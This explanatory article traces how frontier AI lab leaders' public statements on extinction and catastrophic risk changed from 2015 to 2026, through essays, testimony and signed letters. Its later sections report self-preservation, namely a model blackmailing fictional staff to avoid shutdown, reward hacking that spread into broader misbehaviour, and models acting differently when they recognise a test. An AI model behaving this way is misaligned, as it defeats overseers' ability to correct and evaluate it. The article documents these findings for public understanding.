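# Have frontier AI lab leaders' public statements on risk converged or diverged since 2015?

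## Who leads the frontier labs, and what would count as convergence?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Since about 2015, the leaders of these companies have argued in blog posts, Senate hearings, podcasts and signed statements about how dangerous their own products may become. Several have said that AI could kill everyone and have continued to raise billions of dollars to build it. Outsiders deciding how seriously to take these warnings can check whether the leaders, who see the technology first and compete hard with one another, have come to say the same thing.

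Most of the record comes from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The heads of Chinese labs have made far fewer public statements to compare. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reviewed what leading labs had said about extreme risks up to November 2025. It found that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public.

### The companies and the people

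| Company | Founded | Leader | Role in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman | Chief executive |
| | | Greg Brockman | President; runs daily operations |
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind; Google bought it in 2014 | Demis Hassabis | Chairman; chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent |
| | | Shane Legg | Chief AGI Scientist |
| Anthropic | 2021, by former OpenAI staff | Dario Amodei | Chief executive |
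| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 2023, by a co-founder of OpenAI | Elon Musk | Head of SpaceX, which owns the lab |
| Meta | 2004, as Facebook; AI lab since 2013 | Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive |
| | | Yann LeCun | Left in late 2025; executive chairman of AMI Labs |

These people have known one another for years, as colleagues, potential buyers and opponents in court. Hassabis and Legg started DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman. Facebook was interested in buying the company before Google bought it. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, excerpted in the newsletter Obsolete's collection of tech executives' remarks on extinction, Zuckerberg balked when the founders refused to sell without the guarantee of an independent ethics board. Altman, Brockman and Musk were among the founders of OpenAI in December 2015. Musk left its board in 2018, started xAI in 2023, and later sued OpenAI in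 a case that reached a jury in 2026. Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to start Anthropic.

Several lab leaders have recently changed roles. Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive from the start, gave up the post on August 5, 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs daily operations and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Legg has become managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AI's effects on society, as Curi reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (2026). At OpenAI, Altman has kept his title while Brockman has taken charge of more departments. Brockman took over the ChatGPT business in July, as PYMNTS reported in *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After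 Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026), and by late August the newsletter writer Parekh described him in *AI* (2026) as the boss in day-to-day matters.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns his AI lab, xAI. It announced the purchase in February 2026, as Tamsut reported in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (2026), and the lab took the name SpaceXAI in July. LeCun left Meta after roughly twelve years. His startup, AMI Labs, builds "world models", and he considers large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

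### The vocabulary, and how loosely people use it

Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills all or nearly all people. "Existential risk" also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Speakers switch between the two meanings and sometimes use the terms for much smaller harms. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called AI an existential risk in May 2023 and then explained that he meant "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed", which would also describe a large war.

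The informal term p(doom) means a person's stated probability that AI leads to a catastrophe, with no agreed definition of the catastrophe or time frame. In October 2023 Amodei put at 10 to 25% the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". His estimate covered model failure, misuse by people or states, conflict that AI provokes, and a society that cannot cope. His figure for extinction alone can only be lower, and he did not give one. In 2024 Musk estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI "goes bad". The two ranges overlap almost entirely, but this is very little evidence of convergence because the two men may have had different events in mind.

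Amodei's list also distinguishes misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, from misuse, in which it does what a malicious person asks. Schmidt has stressed misuse. A leader who mainly fears terrorists using chatbots may want quite different laws from one who fears misaligned AI.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most mental work, but each lab defines it differently. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the institute's launch essay as requiring all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he likens to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". That sounds like much more than AI that can match one competent office worker. *The New York Times* reported in October 2024 that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology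 once OpenAI's board declared that AGI had arrived, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to use a less demanding definition.

Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI, at which AI is far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Having two terms lets a speaker move a danger to the later stage without denying it. Altman did this in December 2024, when he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less", because many of the safety worries belonged to the long period between AGI and superintelligence. His 2015 warnings were about "superhuman" machines, so by 2024 he may have become less worried, or he may have only attached the same worry to a different term.

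Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems, which speeds up progress. This is why some people think the period after AGI could be short. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that when such systems are close, it might be time to decide whether the whole field should slow down. The DeepMind Institute lists loss of control over these systems among the concerns in its essay.

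### Three questions that leaders run together

Lab leaders who talk about "AI risk" may be discussing how bad it could be, how soon it could come, or what governments should do about it. Leaders who agree on one of these questions may disagree on another. Altman and Amodei both signed the 2023 joint statement on extinction, but in 2025 Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

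A leader's answer to one of these questions can also depend on his answer to another. In 2024 LeCun called fears of an existential threat "complete B.S." and argued that nobody should worry about superintelligence before there was a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. His argument about how bad things could get rests mostly on a claim about timing. Zuckerberg similarly said in April 2024 that he thought nothing the field would be working on "in the next year" was in the ballpark of existential risks. If AI advances faster than the speaker expected, this kind of argument weakens even if his stated level of worry doesn't change, so a sceptic's forecasts deserve as much attention as his reassurances.

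The third question is hard to answer mainly because "slow down" can mean either pausing or pacing. A pause halts the training of AI systems above some level. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. In September 2026, Legg said that a proposal by Amodei to slow the release of frontier models, not pause it, was "worth considering". A count of leaders "for" or "against" a slowdown that mixes the two meanings will show false agreements and disagreements.

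### Convergence, drift and departures

Convergence is a narrowing of the gap between leaders' positions on the same question. Suppose one leader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and another at 15%, and some years later they say 20% and 30%. Both are more worried, but they are still ten percentage points apart. This is parallel drift, in which leaders move in the same direction while the gap between them stays the same. A shared cause can easily produce it, for instance if both have watched the same models improve.

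Measured by ratio, the two leaders moved closer, because the second began three times as worried as the first and ended one and a half times as worried. Ratios suit very small risks, where the thousandfold difference between one in a million and one in a thousand is only about 0.1 percentage points. For figures as large as those Amodei and Musk have given, percentage points are the clearer measure. These figures are rough guesses about loosely described events, though, so a shift of a few points in either direction should not count as convergence or divergence.

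The direction of convergence also matters, because a gap between two leaders can close when the calm one grows frightened or when the frightened one calms down, and these have opposite lessons for the public.

A group can also seem to converge because somebody left it. If three leaders put the risk at 0%, 15% and 20%, their average is about 12% and the range is 20 points. If the leader at 0% resigns, the average rises to 17.5% and the range shrinks to 5 points, even though nobody has changed their mind.

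LeCun's departure from Meta makes the labs' leaders look more worried as a group, though his own view has not changed. While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, any survey of the labs' leading figures included the industry's most outspoken sceptic, but a 2026 survey of the same companies leaves him out. In Forlini's interview *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), he was still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he called Amodei "deluded". Musk's arrival had the same effect. He called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014 but did not run a frontier lab of his own until 2023. A strict count of chief executives would also drop Hassabis in August 2026 because his title changed.

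The remedy is to keep two tallies. One follows the same people throughout and can show whether any of them changed position. The other records whoever holds the top jobs at a given date, which shows what the people with power over frontier models think now. If the second tally converges and the first does not, turnover explains the convergence.

### What different kinds of statement can show

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing if it is false or if they never act on it. A "costly signal" is an act that is credible because someone who did not mean it would be unlikely to accept the losses it involves. Nearly everything lab leaders say about risk is closer to cheap talk, but some kinds of statement are more credible than others. A reasonable ranking, strongest first, is sworn testimony, signed text, long essays, interviews and social media posts. This ranking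 is a judgement based on the consequences of misleading people and how exactly the wording is fixed, and there can be exceptions.

Witnesses under oath before Congress have reason to be truthful because lying is a crime, the transcript is public, and a hostile senator can ask again. But these pressures do little to stop them from leaving things out. In January 2023, Altman described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us". When senators asked him a similar question under oath that May, he did not mention extinction. Later that month he signed the joint statement, which is solely about extinction risk. His testimony alone would have given a misleading picture of his public position.

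A signed text is the only format that guarantees several leaders have answered the same question, because they all sign the same words. But wording that many people can sign tends to be short. The 2023 statement is a single sentence and commits nobody to a probability, a date or a law. A missing signature is even harder to interpret, because a person may decline to sign out of disagreement, caution or dislike of the organisers.

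Essays are good evidence of what a leader wants to stress, because the writer picks the subject and has room to give reasons. Altman opened a February 2015 blog post by calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In "The Intelligence Age", from September 2024, the only risk he named was disruption to jobs. His message changed, but the essays don't show whether his beliefs did.

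Interviews are useful because they catch people off script, but the public sees them after others have quoted and edited them, which can change their meaning. The Future of Life Institute quotes Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". Obsolete's version omits "sort of" but includes the rest of the sentence, in which he says there would be great companies in the meantime, and this makes it sound like a joke. Forlini's headline applies LeCun's "zero concerns" to human extinction, but in the article the phrase refers to recent incidents of AI agents running out of control. When Pichai told CBS's *60 Minutes* in 2023 that the downside of AI was that humanity loses control of the technology, the interviewer's voice-over added that this meant control over disinformation and fake images.

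Social media posts come last because they are short, often combative, and easy to delete, and nobody has to answer follow-up questions. Even a long conversation may not show whether someone means what they posted. Metz describes a dinner at which Musk repeated the arguments from his tweets to Zuckerberg and LeCun, and says no one there could quite tell whether he believed them or was posturing.

Private messages fall outside this order. Musk alleged in his first lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had emailed him in 2015 to say the new lab would "aggressively support all regulation". Altman had no public to impress in a private email, but he did have reason to impress Musk, a rich man who was already warning about AI and whose backing he wanted.

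Leaders speak to audiences with power over their companies, such as senators who can pass laws and investors who can withhold money. SpaceX now reports quarterly earnings to shareholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, so all three leaders have listeners they did not have in 2015. It also matters whether a leader speaks for the company. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind's corporate communications rarely mention extreme risks, although its leaders regularly mention them in interviews. The DeepMind Institute warns readers not to take its essays as Google's official view.

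Small differences in a question can change a leader's answer as much as a change of mind would. Almost anyone is likely to answer yes to "Could AI cause a catastrophe?", while almost any chief executive is likely to answer no to "Will the models you release next year cause one?" The same person can give both answers on the same day without contradiction. Researchers who code collections of leaders' texts have to decide in advance how to treat such pairs, and a reader comparing two quotations from different years has to check which catastrophe, which models and what deadline each speaker was asked about.

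## Who warned of extinction between 2015 and the 2023 joint statement?

Musk and Altman first warned of extinction before either had an AI lab. Legg had done so even earlier, in an interview for a small internet forum. Amodei acknowledged the possibility on a podcast in 2017, and Hassabis mostly signed texts that other people had drafted. In May 2023, Altman, Legg, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. Musk, who had warned more loudly than any of them, did not sign.

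### Legg's estimates of 2011

In 2011, a year after Legg co-founded DeepMind, a contributor to LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI risk, emailed him questions that, unusually, defined the catastrophe in advance. One was how likely "badly done AI" was to lead to human extinction. Legg first said that humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely have a part in it, a remark that NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* repeated years later. He separately estimated the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and doubted that anybody had a good figure.

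The question assumed that developers had built the AI badly, so this was not his overall estimate. If he thought there was a 50% chance of that, and no danger from well-built AI, his overall range would be 2.5 to 25%. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second.

He was more definite about dates. Assuming that no disaster halted progress, he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. According to Time, he had reached the 2028 forecast years before the interview.

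Legg was not confident in any remedy. He wanted much more money for work on the risks but thought that adding funds alone might make things worse. He also did not expect much from abstract safety theory while nobody knew how a human-level system would work. He feared that by the time mainstream researchers started to worry, companies or governments might secretly panic and begin an arms race. By 2017 he was leading DeepMind's safety work, which included a "big red button" for switching off misbehaving machines. He spoke to journalists far less than his co-founders did, so his estimates, the most precise of the period, had one of the smallest audiences.

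### Musk and Altman raise the alarm

Musk reached a much larger public. In August 2014 he tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October, he told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "we are summoning the demon". *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) reported the remark and his call for an international regulatory framework. Musk sounds more hesitant in the longer quotation published by Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). He prefaced his claim that AI was the biggest existential threat with "If I had to guess" and added a "probably". He was "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be some oversight, "maybe at the national and international level".

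Most of these hedges had gone by March 2018, when Musk spoke at the South by Southwest festival in Texas. He called AI "far more dangerous than nukes" (Syrmopoulos, *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’*), but limited the claim to superintelligence. He said narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, would eliminate jobs and improve weapons but did not threaten the species. He also said that "there needs to be a public body that has insight and then oversight" (Preliasco, 2018, *Our Last Innovation?*). The speed of progress alarmed him, and he cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go and reached superhuman strength in about 70 hours.

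Altman gave more of an argument in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which he published in February 2015. He was then running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and OpenAI was founded ten months later. He thought a superhuman machine could kill everyone without being evil. It might be indifferent to people and remove them while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could make use of resources that humans are using. He compared this to people washing their hands, who bear bacteria no ill will but don't want them in the way.

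Developers usually give a program a "fitness function", a score that it tries to maximise. Altman had learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often achieve a high score in ways nobody predicted. He thought someone would probably give a program the goal of surviving and reproducing. Even if nobody did, he argued, survival would be useful for many other goals, because a switched-off program can't score any points.

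He was much less sure about timing. Because software that improves itself could speed up its own development, progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", though he allowed that it might be gradual. He therefore found it hard to have strong opinions on whether machine intelligence was ten or a hundred years away. But he criticized people who accepted the danger and dismissed it as remote, calling this "sloppy, dangerous thinking". He left what to do about the danger to a second post.

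Four months later Altman made his remark about the end of the world, which Fortune (2023) judged at least partly a joke. His other remarks at the event were more earnest. According to Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, he said he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research if he were Barack Obama, and he had recently invested in a company doing such research.

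Legg, Altman and Musk all put AI at the top of their lists of dangers, but their rankings don't show whether they agreed on how likely it was to cause extinction. Someone who gives AI a 1% chance of ending humanity and everything else 0.1% would rank AI first, as would someone who gives AI 50%. Altman thought some other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen, but he put AI first because a virus was unlikely to kill everyone. Of the three, only Legg had given probabilities, and his estimates differed from each other by a factor of ten.

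### Hassabis and Amodei in the early years

Hassabis treated the danger as real but distant. In February 2015, when DeepMind published its Atari-playing program in *Nature*, he told reporters that any technology worth worrying about was decades away, but that it was good to start the conversation. He and his co-founders had demanded an ethics board before selling DeepMind, which suggests he was more concerned than his remarks implied.

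Amodei came to the subject through engineering. In June 2016 he was the lead author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", written with colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper was about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its running example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to take the quickest route across the room, or cover its own cameras if its reward depends on seeing no mess. The paper also covered how people could supervise a robot whose work they have no time to check, how the robot could experiment without doing damage, and how it would cope in surroundings unlike those it was trained in.

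The robot that covers its cameras and Altman's unpredictable fitness function are examples of the same failure, in which a program satisfies its stated objective but defeats the purpose behind it. Amodei and his co-authors discussed this failure without linking it to extinction. They wrote that accidents could be discussed productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative. This was advice about how to do research, and it doesn't show what Amodei privately expected from more capable systems.

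He spoke more openly in July 2017, when he was working at OpenAI. On the podcast of the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he described a range of bad outcomes, the worst being the destruction of humanity, and said he could see no reason in principle why AGI couldn't cause it. This committed him to very little, since he was only saying that it was possible in principle. The earliest figure of his in Obsolete's collection dates from October 2023, though he said then that he had "often" said it.

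### Two texts that almost anyone could sign

A Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 led to the open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter asked for more research on making AI reliable and useful, on the grounds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Its strongest word for harm is "pitfalls", and it contains nothing about extinction or superintelligence. All three founders of DeepMind signed early, as did Musk and LeCun. Altman and Amodei are not on the institute's list of prominent signatories.

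Besides signing the letter, Musk announced a $10 million donation for research grants along the same lines, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. This was a costlier signal than a signature, though he was wealthy enough to afford it easily.

The second text, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), was bolder. Researchers and executives settled on its 23 principles at a meeting in Asilomar, California, in January 2017. According to the institute, the organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of the participants supported. Most of the 23 concern matters such as privacy, transparency and shared prosperity, but the last five deal with the long term. Under one of these, "catastrophic or existential risks" must receive planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Under another, systems able to improve or copy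 themselves recursively need strict safety and control measures.

Musk and Hassabis were among the first 800 or so signers, GeekWire reported. LeCun signed too, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* The word "commensurate" helps explain how he and Musk could endorse the same principle, since it commits signers only to efforts in proportion to the impact they expect, which could be enormous or close to zero. The participants recorded that they had no consensus on how capable AI might become, and recommended only that people avoid strong assumptions about upper limits. The organisers wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* that a major change was coming "over unknown timescales".

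The leaders who signed all accepted that very capable AI was possible, that it could do great harm if it did not do what people wanted, and that nobody could say when it would arrive.

### The quarrel over remedies

The same people already disagreed about what to do. Musk wanted a regulator, Altman proposed public money for research, and Amodei chose research problems he could test on existing systems. Musk and Altman also set up OpenAI to spread the benefits of AI "as broadly and evenly" as possible. Musk later described it as a counterweight to Google, which owned DeepMind.

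Some people who shared the founders' fears objected to this plan. *Should AI Be Open? (2015)*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, contains a parable in which inventors discover how to make a nuclear device as cheaply as a Model T car. They send instructions to every household so that no country can monopolise it. But a device built slightly wrong destroys half the planet, and within a week both halves have been destroyed.

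The disagreement is about which danger is greater. Sharing the technology widely makes sense if the main threat is that one company or government will own superintelligence, but it adds risk if the main threat is a builder's mistake, because more builders could make one. If each builder has an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, the risk is 1% with one builder and about 63% with a hundred. OpenAI's founders could reply that a monopolist might be more careless than other builders, or might use superintelligence to rule everyone else, and the calculation doesn't account for either possibility.

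One Asilomar principle was that development teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". OpenAI went further in its 2018 Charter, promising to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to AGI first. Neither commitment limited the pace of AI development, and no one was responsible for enforcing them.

### January to May 2023

Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the leaders were discussing these dangers in front of a mass audience. Altman used the phrase "lights out for all of us" in an interview with the journalist Connie Loizos, which a LessWrong contributor excerpted in *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*. In the same answer, he said that the importance of safety and alignment work was impossible to overstate and that he wanted to see much more of it.

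Altman's explanation of the danger had changed since 2015. In 2023 he told Loizos that in the short term he was more worried about "an accidental misuse case" than about the AI waking up and deciding to be evil. He added that "traditional AI safety thinkers" reveal a lot about themselves when they describe what AGI will be like. In 2015 he had also dismissed the idea of an evil machine, but he had warned of an indifferent one that kills us while pursuing its goal, and had recommended *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the best thing he had seen on the topic. By 2023 the threat he said he could see clearly was a person with a powerful tool. He feared an equally bad outcome, but from a cause that a company can more plausibly block with filters and usage rules.

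On March 22 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter. Its signers called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" (Zahn, 2023, *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*). The letter opens with a quotation from the Asilomar principles about managing advanced AI with care. Musk signed it, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not, nor did many others at the leading labs.

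Altman complained that the call for a six-month pause lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune (2023). He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If so, a pause might have had little effect on the company.

Self-interest could explain Musk's signature as easily as Altman's refusal. A freeze at the level of GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI from advancing while others caught up, and Musk had incorporated X.AI in Nevada on March 9, two weeks before the letter's date. By July he had launched the company publicly, with a stated mission that included preventing the extinction of mankind, according to another report in Fortune (2023). But he had been asking for government oversight since 2014, long before he founded X.AI. Self-interest also does not explain the other labs' choices well. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were behind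 OpenAI that spring and stood to gain from a freeze, yet their chief executives did not sign either.

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed it, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Legg and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as signatories.

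LeCun, who had signed both earlier texts, did not sign the 2023 statement, and neither did Zuckerberg or Musk. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI with Musk, did sign. At Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed, but the chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not.

### What 22 words can show

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said the text was short so that it could unite people who might disagree about the nature of the risks or how to prevent them. He told Roose that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message".

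| Text | Worst harm named | What the signers wanted | Leaders who signed include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | "Pitfalls" | More research on reliable, useful AI | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Musk, LeCun |
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | "Catastrophic or existential risks" | Precautions in proportion to expected harm | Hassabis, Musk, LeCun |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Loss of control of civilisation | Six months without training beyond GPT-4 | Musk |
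| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction | A "global priority", with no measures named | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Legg |

A signature on the May 2023 statement doesn't show which laws the signer supported or how likely they thought extinction was, because people who disagreed about both could sign it. Someone who wanted to ban superintelligence and someone who wanted a modest research budget could both sign in good conscience. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War, so someone who put the risk at 1% had as good a reason to call it a global priority as someone who put it at 50%.

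The 2023 statement separates those who take the risk of extinction seriously from those who think the idea absurd. The 2015 letter could not do this, and the Asilomar principles barely could, which is why LeCun signed both. He did not sign in 2023, but his views need not have changed, because this statement was the first of the three that he could not interpret to fit them.

Most of the signers had not changed their positions much. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. That description doesn't fit some of them well, since Altman had published his fear eight years earlier, Legg had given a range for the probability of extinction in 2011, and Amodei had acknowledged the risk in 2017. It fits Hassabis better, because he had spent years describing the danger as decades away and then signed a statement that ranked it with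 nuclear war and didn't say it was distant. Even in his case, it is easier to show a change in what he was willing to sign than a change in what he believed. The statement is good evidence that several competitors would now admit the same fear publicly at the same time, but poor evidence that their estimates of the risk had converged.

A leader's absence from the list does not show that he dismissed the risk. Musk had not signed, but Hendrycks told Reuters that day that the organisers had invited him and hoped he would sign within the week. Sorting the leaders by their May signatures alone would put Musk in the same camp as LeCun.

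## How did the warnings change between mid-2023 and summer 2026?

After May 2023, the four leaders who had warned most prominently of catastrophe began to sound less alike. Altman wrote two essays about coming prosperity and mentioned extinction in neither. Amodei published a hopeful essay and then a much longer one about AI's dangers. Hassabis kept calling the risk real but refused to estimate its probability. Musk gave estimates and built his own lab.

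### Altman leaves extinction out

On September 23, 2024, Altman posted "The Intelligence Age" on his personal website. He promised "massive prosperity" and wrote that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, works and that "we will solve the remaining problems". He admitted that this would "not be an entirely positive story", but said the upside is "so tremendous" that people owe it to themselves to work out how to navigate the risks, as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon*. The harm he expected was disruption to the labour market. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) pointed out that he did not try to answer experts who fear that a superintelligent AI could turn on its creators.

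He also warned about building too little. Without enough chips and energy, he wrote, AI would be a scarce resource "that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for rich people. In 2015 he had feared that somebody would build a superhuman machine, a danger that more building would increase, but by 2024 he was recommending more building as the remedy. OpenAI was then close to raising around $6 billion, according to Axios, and investors had reason to prefer the newer argument.

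In *The Gentle Singularity*, published on June 10, 2025, Altman wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". He had earlier deferred many safety concerns until superintelligence was near, and he now raised some of them again. He proposed first solving the alignment problem, which he defined as robustly guaranteeing that AI systems work towards what people collectively want in the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company ...". He also expected "whole classes of jobs" to disappear.

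Altman's example of misalignment was much milder than it had been ten years before. He wrote that social media feeds are misaligned because they exploit people's short-term preferences to keep them scrolling, against their long-term interests. Such a feed can harm millions of people, but they survive and can demand changes. Generalising from this kind of case, Altman expected that "some things will go really wrong" and that a resilient society would learn and adapt. That holds for mistakes people can recover from, but in 2015 he had argued that a superhuman machine might leave no one alive to recover.

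In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it clearly would not be. Altman did put alignment before distribution, and a robust guarantee is a demanding standard, but he did not describe what would happen if companies failed to meet it.

He continued to write about misalignment, concentrated power and job losses, but no longer about extinction. The 2025 essay also does not mention terrorists or criminals using AI, although misuse had been his main short-term worry in January 2023.

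In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home and threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. The suspect had recently written that advances in AI would lead to human extinction, according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI* (2026). Altman responded in a blog post that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that society was going through perhaps its largest change ever. He also asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", as PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* reported. Altman used the phrase "ring of power" to describe how AI "makes people do crazy things", a worry about the people competing for the technology.

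Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* compared this appeal with Altman's record, including his 2015 warning that if humans were no longer the fittest species, "we may go away". Altman could reply that a sincere warning does not justify violence, but anyone who says a technology may kill everybody should expect some listeners to take it literally.

By late July 2026, Sam Altman was discussing extinction again, at least when asked. He said AI probably wouldn't kill everyone, but he did not rule it out and declined to give odds, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

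### Amodei writes about the benefits, then the dangers

A few weeks after "The Intelligence Age", Amodei published his own optimistic essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He began by rejecting the label "doomer" and explaining why he usually talks about risks. He argued that market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices could greatly change the risks. He also thought that AI companies sound like propagandists when they praise AI, and that spending too much time promoting what you sell is "bad for your soul".

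Amodei then described what AI might do for health, neuroscience, poverty, peace and work "if everything goes right". This condition is the main difference between his essay and Altman's, which presented the good outcome as a forecast. Amodei said he was setting the dangers aside to describe the benefits. A count of hopeful and fearful words would score the two essays as similar, but only Amodei told readers that they would have to overcome the risks to reach the future he described.

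In 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That is the top of the 10 to 25% range he gave in October 2023, so he may have become slightly more worried or may have rounded.

He returned to the dangers on January 26, 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asked readers to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should fear from this "country of geniuses". He named five dangers:

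- The AI systems might have aims of their own and overpower humanity.
- Terrorists or disturbed individuals might use obedient systems to kill on a huge scale.
- A dictator, a government or a company might use them to seize power.
- Peaceful systems might still cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands.
- Rapid change might destabilise society indirectly, for example by altering human biology or by leaving people without a sense of purpose.

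On terrorism, he argued that AI could give a "disturbed loner" the ability to make a biological weapon. People who already have that ability usually have a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, so they seldom have the motive. Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He thought the best objection was that few killers would have the patience for a project lasting months, but he called this "very flimsy protection" because such an attack only has to happen once.

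Amodei wrote that people should probably worry substantially more about powerful actors than about lone attackers. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that compete in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He found it "somewhat awkward" to include his own industry, but AI companies control the data centres and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

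### His case against both doom and dismissal

The first danger on Amodei's list is closest to the fear behind the 2023 statement, and he argued about it on two fronts.

He said pessimists argue that a model trained on a great variety of tasks learns to seek power in general, because gaining power helps with almost all of them. In their account, the model then seeks power in the real world and disempowers or destroys humanity in the process. Altman's 2015 point that survival is useful for many goals is a simpler version of this argument.

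Amodei answered that the argument assumes a model pursues one narrow goal and works out the means to it. His researchers had found instead that models absorb a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that later training seems mostly to select among them. He added that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat stories about training turn out wrong. He therefore denied that misalignment was "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles".

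The opposite camp holds that a model will do what its developers trained it to do, and is no more likely to rebel than a robot vacuum cleaner. Amodei, who attributed this view to LeCun in a footnote, responded with a list of experiments. When Anthropic's researchers told its model Claude that it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch, and models from other major developers often did the same. In another experiment, the researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, and then began to misbehave in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a "bad person".

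Critics say that experiments like these entrap the model. Amodei replied that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers notice only afterwards, and that the cheating experiment had used real production training environments. He also doubted that testing before release would catch every problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised during some tests that it was being tested, and another model behaved worse when researchers altered it internally to make it believe it was not being tested.

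He takes a position between the two. He argues that models are becoming more intelligent and more persistent, that their makers cannot fully predict or control them, and that some of their strange behaviour will be destructive. In his view, the danger does not depend on any particular theory of why models would seek power. A model might copy the rebellious machines of science fiction, or decide that people deserve extermination for how they treat animals.

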